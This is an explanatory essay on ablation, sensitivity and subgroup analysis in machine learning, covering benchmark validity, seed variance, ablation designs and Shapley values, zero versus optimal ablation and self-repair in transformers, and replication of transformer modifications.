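# Ablation, sensitivity and subgroup analysis as tests of whether a machine-learning result will generalise

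## What does it mean for a machine-learning result to generalise?

A machine-learning result is a claim based on an experiment, for example that method A beats method B, that a model detects 98% of fractures, or that certain training data causes a certain behaviour. The result generalises if the claim stays true when something about the experiment changes, such as the patients, the code or the size of the model. Papers usually report a result as one number from one setup, which gives little idea of what another setup would produce. Three kinds of analysis give a better idea without running a whole new study. Ablation means removing or replacing part of the system and measuring how the outcome changes. Sensitivity analysis means varying the assumptions and settings behind the result to see whether the conclusion changes. Subgroup analysis means breaking the score down by kind of case, for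 example by patient age.

### How a model gets its score

A model learns from a training set, which consists of examples that usually come with the right answers. Researchers then measure it on a test set, made up of examples they kept out of training, because a model can score well on familiar examples by memorising them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

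When many groups test their models on the same data, the test becomes a benchmark. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) calls a dataset together with a metric a learning problem, and defines a benchmark as a learning problem that people treat as an indicator of progress on some broader task. For example, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a learning problem once it has a metric, such as the percentage of photographs that a model labels correctly, and the broader task is classifying images. A high score is good evidence that a model can label ImageNet photographs, but weaker evidence that it can classify images in general.

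Researchers also need a baseline to compare a new method with. Both will have hyperparameters, settings that the developer chooses before training and that the model does not learn from data, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the model adjusts at each step. Training is also partly random, since the model typically starts from random values and sees the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so changing only the seed repeats the run with different ones.

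A single accuracy figure often doesn't show enough about a classifier's errors. Suppose a fracture detector is tested on 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a fracture. It flags 98 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 98%. It correctly passes 810 of the 900 X-rays without a fracture, so its specificity is 90%. (Sensitivity in this sense is unrelated to sensitivity analysis.) A developer can catch more fractures by lowering the score threshold at which the detector flags an X-ray, but this also produces more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises this trade-off between sensitivity and specificity across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

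The 98% is uncertain, because another 100 fractures would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 out of 100 repeated samples. For 98 fractures detected out of 100, the range is about 93% to just over 99%, so a detector that misses one fracture in fourteen could have produced this score. With larger samples, the margin on either side is close to 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of cases. For 980 fractures detected out of 1,000, that is 0.9 percentage points.

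### What a result may have to survive

"Generalise" can mean carrying over from the training set to the test set, from one population to another, or from an experiment to the real world. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) call it a "suitcase word", a term that packs several meanings together, and argue that mixing these meanings up leads people to overestimate current systems. One of their examples is a paper that reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. The classifier had low error on test images drawn from the same distribution as its training images, whereas a dermatologist has to cope with unpredictable changes.

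To generalise, a result may have to hold on new examples of the same kind, with new seeds, in another implementation, in a larger model, or on another dataset or population. An ordinary held-out test set covers only the first of these.

Even a held-out test set can overstate how well a model generalises. In CIFAR-100, a popular set of small labelled images, 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set, and performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms once researchers removed them. Developers who repeatedly check their scores on the same test set may also end up fitting their models to its examples. Liao and colleagues report that a decade of reuse produced little or no such overfitting on ImageNet, several other well-known benchmarks and more than 100 public competitions, though most of that evidence concerns classification. The risk may be greater with newer practices.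 *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies automated searches for better prompts and programs, which reuse the benchmark items during tuning. The winner of such a search may have done well on those items partly by luck, so its score may not estimate how the system would do on fresh data.

Whether a result holds under new random seeds is a separate question. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments on image classification and time-series forecasting. In each experiment, they trained the model 100 times, changing only the seed, to get a distribution of scores. The forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as the image classifiers, and a good average score did not guarantee a narrow spread. Someone who trains such a model only once gets one score from that distribution and cannot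 tell whether it is typical.

This spread is easily confused with the confidence interval, and two recent papers seem to disagree about which matters more because they used seeds differently. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a new model with each seed and found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error of its 1,000-item benchmark, which was ±3.4 percentage points. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, used three seeds to repeat runs of one finished model, with settings that left almost no randomness in its answers. It reports standard deviations below 0.5 points and calls the choice of test items the dominant source of uncertainty. A paper that reports running three seeds may have done either, but only retraining shows whether a training method works reliably.

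Using a different implementation of the same method can change a result by more than either of these. Liao and colleagues describe a comparison of three codebases for TRPO, an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. On the same simulated task, the best codebase earned an average reward of nearly 2,000 and the next best earned 500. All three nominally implemented the same method, so a new method reported to beat TRPO may have beaten only one implementation of it.

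Hardly anyone can afford to repeat an experiment on the largest models, so researchers train small ones and extrapolate. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that small experiments alone cannot establish that the extrapolation is sound. Establishing this requires further experiments at a larger scale.

When most readers ask whether a result will hold up, they mean on another dataset or population, which is the hardest case to reason about. Models that score higher on ImageNet are not likely to score higher on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, even though pre-training on ImageNet does help there. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the fact that nobody has defined the population of datasets from which a study's four or five benchmarks come. A test set is a sample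 from some population of examples, but without a similar population of datasets, it is unclear in what sense a finding on those benchmarks extends to others. Adding more benchmarks may also help less than it appears to, since several datasets can share the same biases, as *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns.

Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, offer a partial solution. The researcher first declares which factors of the study stay fixed and which vary at random, for example a fixed model and metric with randomly drawn datasets. The validity of the study is then the probability that two independent repetitions of the same size give results within a chosen tolerance of each other. They applied this to an earlier comparison of 32 ways of turning categories into numbers. In the median setup, it took about 15 datasets for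 two repetitions to have a 95% chance of agreeing closely on which methods were best. In a sample of 103 papers from leading conferences, Liao and colleagues found that more than 65% used three datasets or fewer. The figure of 15 applies only to one comparison and one tolerance, and a study of two methods with a large gap between them would need fewer. Still, many published rankings probably rest on too few datasets to be stable. The calculation also covers only the pool of datasets that a study draws on. Extending it to unseen datasets requires that the pool be representative, which again depends on the missing definition.

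### Internal and external validity

The social sciences have long distinguished internal from external validity, and Liao and colleagues applied the distinction to machine learning in a review of 107 survey papers from computer vision, language processing, recommender systems and other fields. Internal validity concerns a single learning problem, and when it fails, the measurement itself is wrong. Threats to it include weak baselines, differences between implementations, contaminated test sets and overfitting through test-set reuse. External validity concerns how that learning problem relates to others or to the broader task. Changing the code or the random seed therefore tests internal validity, while changing the dataset or population tests external validity. A year later, in the workshop paper *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, Liao, Taori and Schmidt (2022)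 wrote that new methods often disappoint on datasets similar to their own benchmarks and that external validity remained understudied.

The review also describes algorithm transfer, in which a comparison between models carries over to new data even if their scores do not. ResNet, an image-recognition design, beat an older design called VGG on ImageNet and again on CIFAR-10. It would still have beaten VGG if both had lost ten points on the second dataset, whereas the claim "this model detects 98% of fractures" would be false after a ten-point loss. Claims about absolute performance are more fragile, and they are the ones a hospital has to rely on.

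König and colleagues use the terms slightly differently. For them, internal validity means that an estimate reflects a real causal effect. If recent models with a new architecture score better than older ones, the architecture may not be the reason, because training data improved over the same years. They add statistical validity (is the estimate reliable given a finite sample?) and construct validity (do the treatment and the measured outcome match the research question?). They treat whether an effect holds in a larger model as a question of external validity, since an effect can be real in a small model and absent in a big one.

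### What the three analyses contribute

Ablation shows which part of a system produces the result. Sensitivity analysis shows which choices the result depends on, and slicing shows which cases it holds for. A slice is any subset of the test examples that share a property, and a subgroup is a slice made up of people or their cases. Because an analyst can slice the data in so many ways, slicing requires a correction for multiple comparisons. When nobody has labelled the slices in advance, it also requires an algorithmic search for them, called slice discovery.

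Ablation, sensitivity and subgroup analysis give indirect evidence about generalisation, because they vary an existing experiment rather than test the result in a new setting. Suppose that the fracture detector reads the referring doctor's note along with the image, and that its sensitivity falls from 98% to 80% when its developers remove the note. Much of the result then depends on the notes, and the detector may well do worse at a hospital where doctors write them differently, but the ablation does not measure its sensitivity there. Likewise, if the detector beats its baseline at only one learning rate, a team using other settings may well fail to reproduce the improvement, but a team would have to try it to find out.

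Slicing can come closer to a forecast. Suppose the test set holds 900 fractures from fixed scanners and 100 from portable ones, and the detector finds 894 (99.3%) of those from fixed scanners and 86 (86%) of those from portable ones, or 98% overall. A second hospital that takes 70% of its X-rays with portable scanners should expect the detector to find roughly 0.3 × 99.3 + 0.7 × 86 = 90% of fractures. This estimate assumes that each rate carries over unchanged, which only X-rays from the second hospital can confirm. If the second hospital has a type of scanner that the first lacks, the test set has no slice from which to estimate the detection rate for that scanner.

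### Where the demand for these analyses came from

The word "ablation" comes from biology, where it means removing tissue. Its use in artificial intelligence goes back to a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition by Allen Newell, one of the field's founders. Engineers had designed each component of a speech system, but it was unclear what each one contributed to the whole, and removing it was a way to find out. The method requires a system that can still run, though less well, with a part missing.

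Much later, in a short workshop paper, *Winner's Curse?*, Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018) argued that empirical rigour had not kept up with the pace of new results, and asked for careful tuning, sliced analysis and ablation in every empirical paper. Sculley has since come to think that the standard evaluation methods fall short for generative models. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) note that such models have nearly unbounded inputs and outputs and typically no well-defined right answer. This presumably also makes it harder to decide which slices to check.

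In the same year as the workshop paper, Lipton and Steinhardt made a related complaint. They wrote that authors too often propose many changes at once without a proper ablation, so readers believe all the changes are necessary when a single one may account for the gain. Sometimes none of the changes accounts for it. In one case they cite, a re-test showed that improvements credited to new language-model architectures had come from better hyperparameter tuning, and a design hardly modified since 1997 performed best. But they also call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method" and sometimes impractical on a limited computing budget, and they point to robustness checks and the close study of errors as other ways to understand a method.

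## How does removing a part measure what it contributes?

Most new methods combine several changes. A paper might introduce a new kind of layer, an extra term in the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and a cleaner dataset, and report that together they beat the baseline by ten points. In an ablation, researchers run versions of the system with only some of these parts, to try to work out how much of the ten-point gain each part contributes. They can choose these versions in several ways, and the choice can affect whether a part looks valuable or nearly worthless.

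### The designs

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes three common designs. Leave-one-out removes one part from the full system and runs the system again, and the drop in score is that part's contribution. Add-one-in adds the parts to the baseline one at a time. A component swap replaces the part with a simpler or standard alternative, such as an ordinary loss in place of a custom one.

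Most papers use leave-one-out or add-one-in, but Krishnamachari considers the swap the most rigorous design wherever a part has a natural simpler counterpart, presumably because removal compares the part with nothing. Suppose a paper proposes a neural network that decides which computing job to run next. Beating a system with no scheduling rule would be little evidence that the rule had to be a neural network, so a better test is whether the network beats "first come, first served".

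A full factorial design tests every combination of parts. It requires the most runs, but it shows how each part's effect depends on which others are present.

### What has to stay the same

Taking out a part usually changes something else too, and the comparison isolates the part only if the researchers correct for that. There are three common cases:

- **Parameters.** If a new layer holds 10 million of a model's 100 million parameters, the model without it is 10% smaller, and a smaller model may score lower whatever the layer does. The researchers can widen the remaining layers until the counts match.
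- **Compute.** An extra loss term may need a second pass through the network at every step. The version without it then trains on less computation, so a fair comparison gives it more steps.
- **Data.** A model that loses one of its three data sources also has fewer examples. Topping up from the other two sources separates the value of that source from the value of having more data.

A baseline can't always match the full model in everything at once. A layer that reuses existing weights adds computation but no parameters, so a baseline with equal compute has to differ in some other way, such as training for longer. Which quantity to match depends on the claim. A claim that the layer makes better use of a fixed model size needs a baseline with equal parameters, while a claim that it makes better use of a training budget needs one with equal compute.

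The variants also need the same seeds and test conditions as the main result. Krishnamachari warns against the common practice of running ablations with one seed in one condition, because a part that helps on average but hurts in rare cases will look fine. A difference smaller than the spread among repeat runs (the noise floor) can't show whether the part helps or hurts. If the developers tuned the hyperparameters only for the full system, the reduced version may do badly because those settings don't suit it.

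### An example with two parts

Suppose that a baseline scores 70 and that researchers have two improvements, A and B. They run all four combinations under equal conditions:

| System | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 70 |
| Baseline + A | 78 |
| Baseline + B | 77 |
| Baseline + A + B | 80 |

Removing A from the full system lowers the score from 80 to 77, so A is worth 3 points by removal. B is worth 2 by the same measure. Adding A to the baseline raises the score from 70 to 78, so A is worth 8 points by addition, and B is worth 7. A and B together raise the score by 10 points, but the removal figures add up to 5 and the addition figures to 15.

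The mismatch comes from the interaction between A and B, which is the full system's score minus the score it would have if the two gains added up. If they did, the score would be 70 + 8 + 7 = 85. The actual score is 80, so the interaction is −5. A negative interaction means that the parts overlap. Perhaps both fix the same kind of error, so B adds little once A is present.

If a paper adds parts cumulatively, their contributions do sum to 10 points, but each part's share depends on the order. If A goes in first, A gets 8 points and B gets 2. If B goes in first, B gets 7 and A gets 3. Authors who want A to look like the main idea can add it first, and all their reported numbers will still be correct.

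The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, removes this dependence by averaging a part's gain over every possible order. For A that is (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5, and for B it is (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5.

| Method | A | B | Sum | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | 3 | 2 | 5 | What would the full system lose without this part? |
| Addition | 8 | 7 | 15 | What would the baseline gain from this part alone? |
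| Shapley value | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 | What is this part's share of the total gain? |

An engineer who wants to simplify the finished system needs the removal figures, and a team that can adopt only one of the two improvements needs the addition figures. The Shapley values help divide credit, but they don't predict the outcome of any single change, since no two of the four systems differ by 5.5 points.

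Shapley values also hide the interaction between parts. Suppose a model scores 70 with neither A nor B, and 80 with either or both. The parts are fully redundant, so each is worth 0 by removal and 10 by addition. Now suppose the model scores 80 only with both parts, and 70 otherwise. Each part is then worth 10 by removal and 0 by addition. The Shapley values are 5 and 5 in both cases, although only in the first can either part be removed without lowering the score.

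Redundancy is the main reason to distrust a leave-one-out table full of small numbers. Each part looks useless because the other can still do the same job, and a reader who therefore removes both will lose all ten points. Fixed thresholds make this worse. *AblateCell* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents that reproduces published "virtual cell" models and then ablates them, labels a part critical if removing it changes the score by at least 5%. In the example, 5% of 80 is 4 points, so neither A nor B would be labelled critical.

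If two parts overlap in what they contribute, only a run with both removed reveals it. Testing every combination of k parts takes 2^k runs, because each part is either in or out. That is 8 runs for three parts, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Leave-one-out needs only k + 1 runs, or 11 for ten parts. With five seeds per version, ten parts take 55 training runs with leave-one-out and 5,120 with every combination.

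Some methods avoid testing every combination of parts. Removing parts in pairs takes another 45 runs for ten parts and catches every two-way overlap. Krishnamachari also mentions fractional factorial designs, which run a structured subset of the combinations and still allow estimates of the main effects and some chosen interactions. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, includes Neuron Shapley, which assigns such values to single neurons.

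### Choosing which ablations to run

*AblateCell* treats the choice of which parts to test as a search problem. The system can run far fewer ablations than there are parts, so it picks each new one to reduce uncertainty about which parts have the largest effects. This saves runs, but a search that ranks parts by removing them one at a time will still miss redundant parts.

Choosing which parts to ablate takes judgement about the method, and *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) measures how well language models do it. In one task, which covers 83 papers with 230 ablations, the model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations. A panel of three models then compares these with the ones the authors ran. In the other task, the model reads one of 350 conference submissions and proposes two missing ablations. The reference answers are the ablations that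 reviewers asked for.

In a version of the benchmark updated with 2026 models, GPT-5.4 did best, though it was also one of the three judges. Averaged over the two tasks, it found 45% of the reference ablations, and a third of its proposals matched one. Ten PhD students who tried the first task on one paper each had an F1 score, which combines these two rates, of about 0.65, against 0.42 for the best model. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so 45% is probably a low estimate of what models can find now.

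Abramovich and Chechik checked how often GPT-5.4's good proposals for the author task failed to match the reference because the paper's authors had not thought of them. Of 105 proposals, 58 matched and only 7 of the other 47 were valuable, so gaps in the reference list explained few of the mismatches. The models were better at proposing to delete a part than at proposing a sensible replacement, and the modifications they suggested were often just different hyperparameter values. This is a weakness because 59% of the papers' own ablations were modifications. An earlier benchmark, *AbGen* (2025), sets a narrower task, in which the model designs an ablation for a part that the researchers have already chosen.

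### Removing a part from a trained model

Researchers can retrain the system without a part, or train the full system once and then disable that part. The two procedures measure different things, as *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) explains for input features. Analysing a trained model shows which features it relies on, while retraining without a feature shows how much performance would suffer if that feature were unavailable.

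Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from records that contain both age and year of birth, and that after training it uses age and ignores year of birth. Blanking out age in the trained model would ruin its predictions, but a model retrained without age would predict just as well by using year of birth instead. Retraining also avoids giving the model inputs unlike any it saw in training, though it takes more computation.

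Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, and many researchers want to understand one particular model anyway, so they work on the finished network. Nearly all such work concerns the transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and consists of a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a block that processes each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. At the end, the model converts this total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The token with the highest logit is the most probable.

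Because the total is a sum, a researcher can replace one head's term in it and leave the rest of the network alone. In 2019 Michel and colleagues did this for each of the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts that for most heads, the change had little effect. Those heads may do little, but the two-part example suggests that they may instead overlap. Two further complications apply only to trained models.

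### What to put in the part's place

The first complication is that the later layers need some value where the missing output used to be. They learned to work with the outputs that the part normally produces, and an unfamiliar value can confuse them. There are four main choices:

- **Zero ablation** sets the output to zero.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average over many inputs.
- **Resample ablation** uses the output that the part produced on another, randomly chosen input.
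- **Optimal ablation** uses whichever constant does the least damage.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model, even though it seems a natural way to represent absence. Suppose a part outputs 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the rest. The later layers have never received a zero from it. The mean, 5, never occurs either, but it is much closer to the values they normally receive. A resampled value, 4 or 6, is always realistic in itself but may contradict everything else the model has computed about the current input.

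*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, separates a head's output into its average and its variation across inputs. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation. In preliminary tests with mean ablation, the study found little difference between groups of heads. It therefore relied on zero ablation and treated a large effect as evidence only that removing the head completely impairs the model.

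*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value does harm. Deletion removes information about the current input, and ablation is meant to measure the effect of this loss. Spoofing inserts wrong information, which makes a part look more important than it is because the model treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never arose in training.

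To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed without the part. They replace the part's output with the constant a\* that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

a\* = argmin over a of E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

Here X is an input drawn at random from the task, M(X) is the intact model's prediction, and M_A(X, a) is the prediction when part A always outputs a. L measures how far apart the two predictions are, and E is the average over inputs. There is no formula for a\*, so the search for it starts from the mean and adjusts the constant step by step, much as in ordinary training. The part's importance is the average loss that remains at a\*.

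No replacement that ignores the current input can give a lower loss than the best constant found by the search. The search already covers fixed constants such as zero. The loss from a randomly drawn value is an average of the losses from different constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". Such sentences also allow counterfactual ablation, which replaces the part's output with its output on a matched sentence containing different names. (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls this "resample".) Counterfactual ablation causes little spoofing, so it is a good standard for judging the other methods, but for many tasks nobody can construct a matched sentence.

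| Replacement | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of this method's loss (median part) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median part, zero ablation gave about nine times the loss of optimal ablation, and mean ablation gave about three times. The excess must come from spoofing rather than lost information, because the optimal constant carries no information about the input either.

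Optimal ablation produces the lowest figure by construction, so the low figure alone doesn't prove that the method is right. The correlation with counterfactual ablation is better evidence, and so is an experiment on circuits, which are small sets of connections that suffice for a task. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. When Li and Janson did this with the other methods, the damage on the names task was 84–85% lower for circuits found by a search program than for the circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. With optimal ablation, it was only 29% lower. Much of the hand-made circuit's apparent failure therefore came from the values that replaced the missing parts.

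Optimal ablation gives an importance of zero to a part that always outputs the same large number, even if the model would collapse without it, because the best constant replacement is that same number. Mean ablation does the same. Both measure only what a part contributes about the particular input, whereas zero ablation also measures its constant contribution.

### When the rest of the model compensates

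Ablation can also underestimate what a part contributes. After a researcher disables one part, later parts may change their output in a way that makes up for some of the loss. This is known as self-repair.

To detect whether later layers compensate for an ablated part, researchers compare two quantities. The part's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. Its total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the part and let every later layer react. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since breaking a part should also disrupt the parts that depend on it.

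In one study, researchers gave a model of 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport a given player plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and recorded how the direct effects of all later layers changed. In the middle of the network, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logits. At that rate, a layer that had supplied one logit would appear to contribute only 0.3. Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit and now lowered it less. The model compensated even though it had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and had been suggested as the cause.

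In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) also looked for self-repair, but by ablating single attention heads on general text in several families of models. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 logits but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was partial on average and very uneven. For the same head, it could be absent on one token and exceed the original effect on the next, so that the model did better without the head.

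Some of this compensation comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head raises the scale by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other part has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda attribute very roughly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. The effect is strongest under zero ablation, which shrinks the stream most. Zero ablation can therefore overstate a part's importance through spoofing and understate it through rescaling, and these errors need not cancel.

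How much this matters depends on the purpose. Rushing and Nanda note that someone searching for a circuit only needs to sort important parts from unimportant ones. A few parts matter far more than the rest, so they are often still classified as important even when their effect is greatly underestimated. Borderline parts can still be misclassified, and a part with complete backup will look irrelevant.

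GPT-2 small has a well-documented case of near-complete backup. On the names task, three heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than its rival's, and that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The pattern is almost the same in the two-part example, where removing A lowers the score by 3 points and removing B lowers it by 2, but removing both lowers it by 10, twice the sum.

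Gong and colleagues' method finds such backups without testing all 2^k combinations. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the two-part example, B contributes 2 points when A is present and 7 when A is absent, and the increase of 5 reveals the overlap. The ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of those particular main heads and not to damage in general. However, the analyst has to know the main heads before the search begins.

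Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many later parts constantly counteract an earlier part in proportion to its signal, so removing the signal also removes the counteracting effect. On their account, there is no idle "backup" that switches on when the earlier part is removed. Suppose one part adds 1 to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the first part removes both contributions and lowers the logit by only 0.3, which looks as if a backup had restored the other 0.7.

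To tell this apart from a switch, they varied the signal gradually. Their models judged statements true or false, and each true statement had a false partner with nearly the same wording. They set a key neuron to values between its activation on the statement and its activation on the partner, and described each value as a dose λ, where +1 is the normal signal, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the partner's signal. A switch would show up as a jump at some dose. Instead, the contribution of a later part r to the verdict followed a straight line:

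E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

If the slope γ_r is negative, the part works against the key neuron. Of the 81 later parts tested across four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at other doses fairly well. The formula also allows for a part that seems idle. With own_r = 2 and γ_r = −2, the part contributes nothing at the normal dose and 2 at the midpoint, without any switch.

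The dose gives another reason to be careful with zero ablation. Suppose the key neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting the neuron to the midpoint, 4, removes the signal. Setting it to zero goes well past the partner's value, to a dose of −2, which creates a strong signal for "false" instead of removing the signal. Because the dose depends on each pair's activations, zero ablation applies a different dose to every statement.

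Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues claim to have found one. Their evidence is strong for the parts they measured, but nearly all of it comes from one true-or-false task with a one-word answer. On the names task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fitted the line. It seems safer to say that standing opposition explains much of self-repair than all of it.

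The amount of self-repair also varies with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, again on the names task. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name until the lost direct contribution came to 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, so the right name's lead grew slightly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits stayed lost. Ablation would therefore suggest that these heads are useless in the smaller model, though it shows that they matter in the larger one.

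Size can't be the only factor, since McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in a model of 7 billion parameters, though they studied whole layers, a different task and a different family of models. Compensation also occurs when parts are degraded rather than deleted. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in the 410-million-parameter model at very low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

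### From an explanation to a prediction

An ablation tests an explanation of a result, and that explanation has consequences in other settings. This gives only indirect evidence about those settings, so Krishnamachari recommends pairing an ablation with tests on new data.

Suppose the developers of a fracture detector add a step that evens out the contrast of X-rays, and the share of fractures the detector finds rises from 90% to 95%. They believe the step helps because their scanners produce images of differing contrast. Removing the step brings the figure back to 90%, which shows that the step is responsible for the gain but not why. They then replace it with a step that sharpens the images and leaves the contrast alone. If the figure stays at 90%, image processing in general isn't enough to produce the gain, and their explanation has passed a harder test than removal alone.

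If the explanation is right, the step will help at hospitals with a mixture of scanners and do almost nothing at a hospital where every image has the same contrast. If the hospital with uniform images also gains five points, the explanation was wrong, even though the ablation was accurate, and the developers no longer have a reason to expect the gain at one hospital and not another.

Gupta and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why small models repair themselves better. In the 410-million-parameter model, certain heads constantly suppress the correct name by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of its lead, and they suppress it less when the retrieval heads fail. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the suppression is only 0.2 logits, or 5% of the lead, so reducing it can restore much less. If the explanation is right, models with little suppression should be more fragile, and an engineer could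 check for this by measuring suppression in the intact model before compressing it. Larger models also showed weaker repair in OPT, a second model family, but all of this evidence comes from the names task.

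## Do reported improvements survive new code and repeated runs?

An ablation compares versions of one system in its developers' own code, so it can't show whether a gain will appear in anyone else's. Testing that requires writing the method again, running it beside a baseline under equal conditions, and repeating the runs often enough to tell a gain from luck. Two large studies, five years apart, did this for modifications to the transformer. Both concluded that most modifications don't help, but the later study's evidence is weaker than its statistics make it appear.

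### More than 40 modifications in one codebase

In the three years after the transformer appeared, researchers proposed many changes to it, but few came into wide use. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, implemented more than 40 of these changes in a single codebase and compared each with a baseline of 223 million parameters. They held the hyperparameters fixed and matched either parameter count or computation where they could. They first trained each model to fill gaps in web text, then trained it further on language understanding, summarising and answering questions. They also trained each variant separately to translate English into German.

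Their basic measure was the loss on held-out text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. To see how much it varied by chance, they trained every variant five times for an eighth of the full training length. The baseline's loss averaged 2.182, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) of 0.005. SwiGLU, which changes the non-linear step inside each MLP, averaged 2.127. That is 11 standard deviations below the baseline, so chance can't explain it. GeLU, another change to the same step, averaged 2.179, too close to the baseline to count as a difference.

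Most modifications didn't help. Those that did were mainly of three kinds:

- **Small changes.** SwiGLU and the similar GeGLU improved nearly every score at no extra cost. So did RMS normalisation, a simpler way of keeping the values inside the network at a steady size, which also made training faster.
- **Bigger or slower models.** The Switch Transformer has 1.1 billion parameters, though it uses only some of them for each token. Another method, the mixture of softmaxes, ran almost 40% slower than the baseline.
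- **Methods from the same codebase.** The Switch Transformer belongs here too, along with some versions of a design called Synthesizer.

Narang and colleagues conjectured that improvements may depend strongly on implementation details, because some methods succeeded in the codebase where they were developed. A method that relies on an unreported detail of its original code would do well there and fail elsewhere. However, some of the study's authors had invented these methods, so they may also have known best how to implement them.

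Narang and colleagues reached their conjecture largely by ruling out alternatives. Their code came close to reproducing the original transformer's translation score, so the codebase was probably not at fault. They asked the creators of 12 techniques to check the new implementations, and all six who replied said they were correct. Poor settings were harder to rule out. Narang and colleagues argued that a really useful change shouldn't need special settings, and that the shared settings should have happened to suit a few of the methods. They retuned only one method, the Universal Transformer. After 25 attempts, its loss had fallen from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182.

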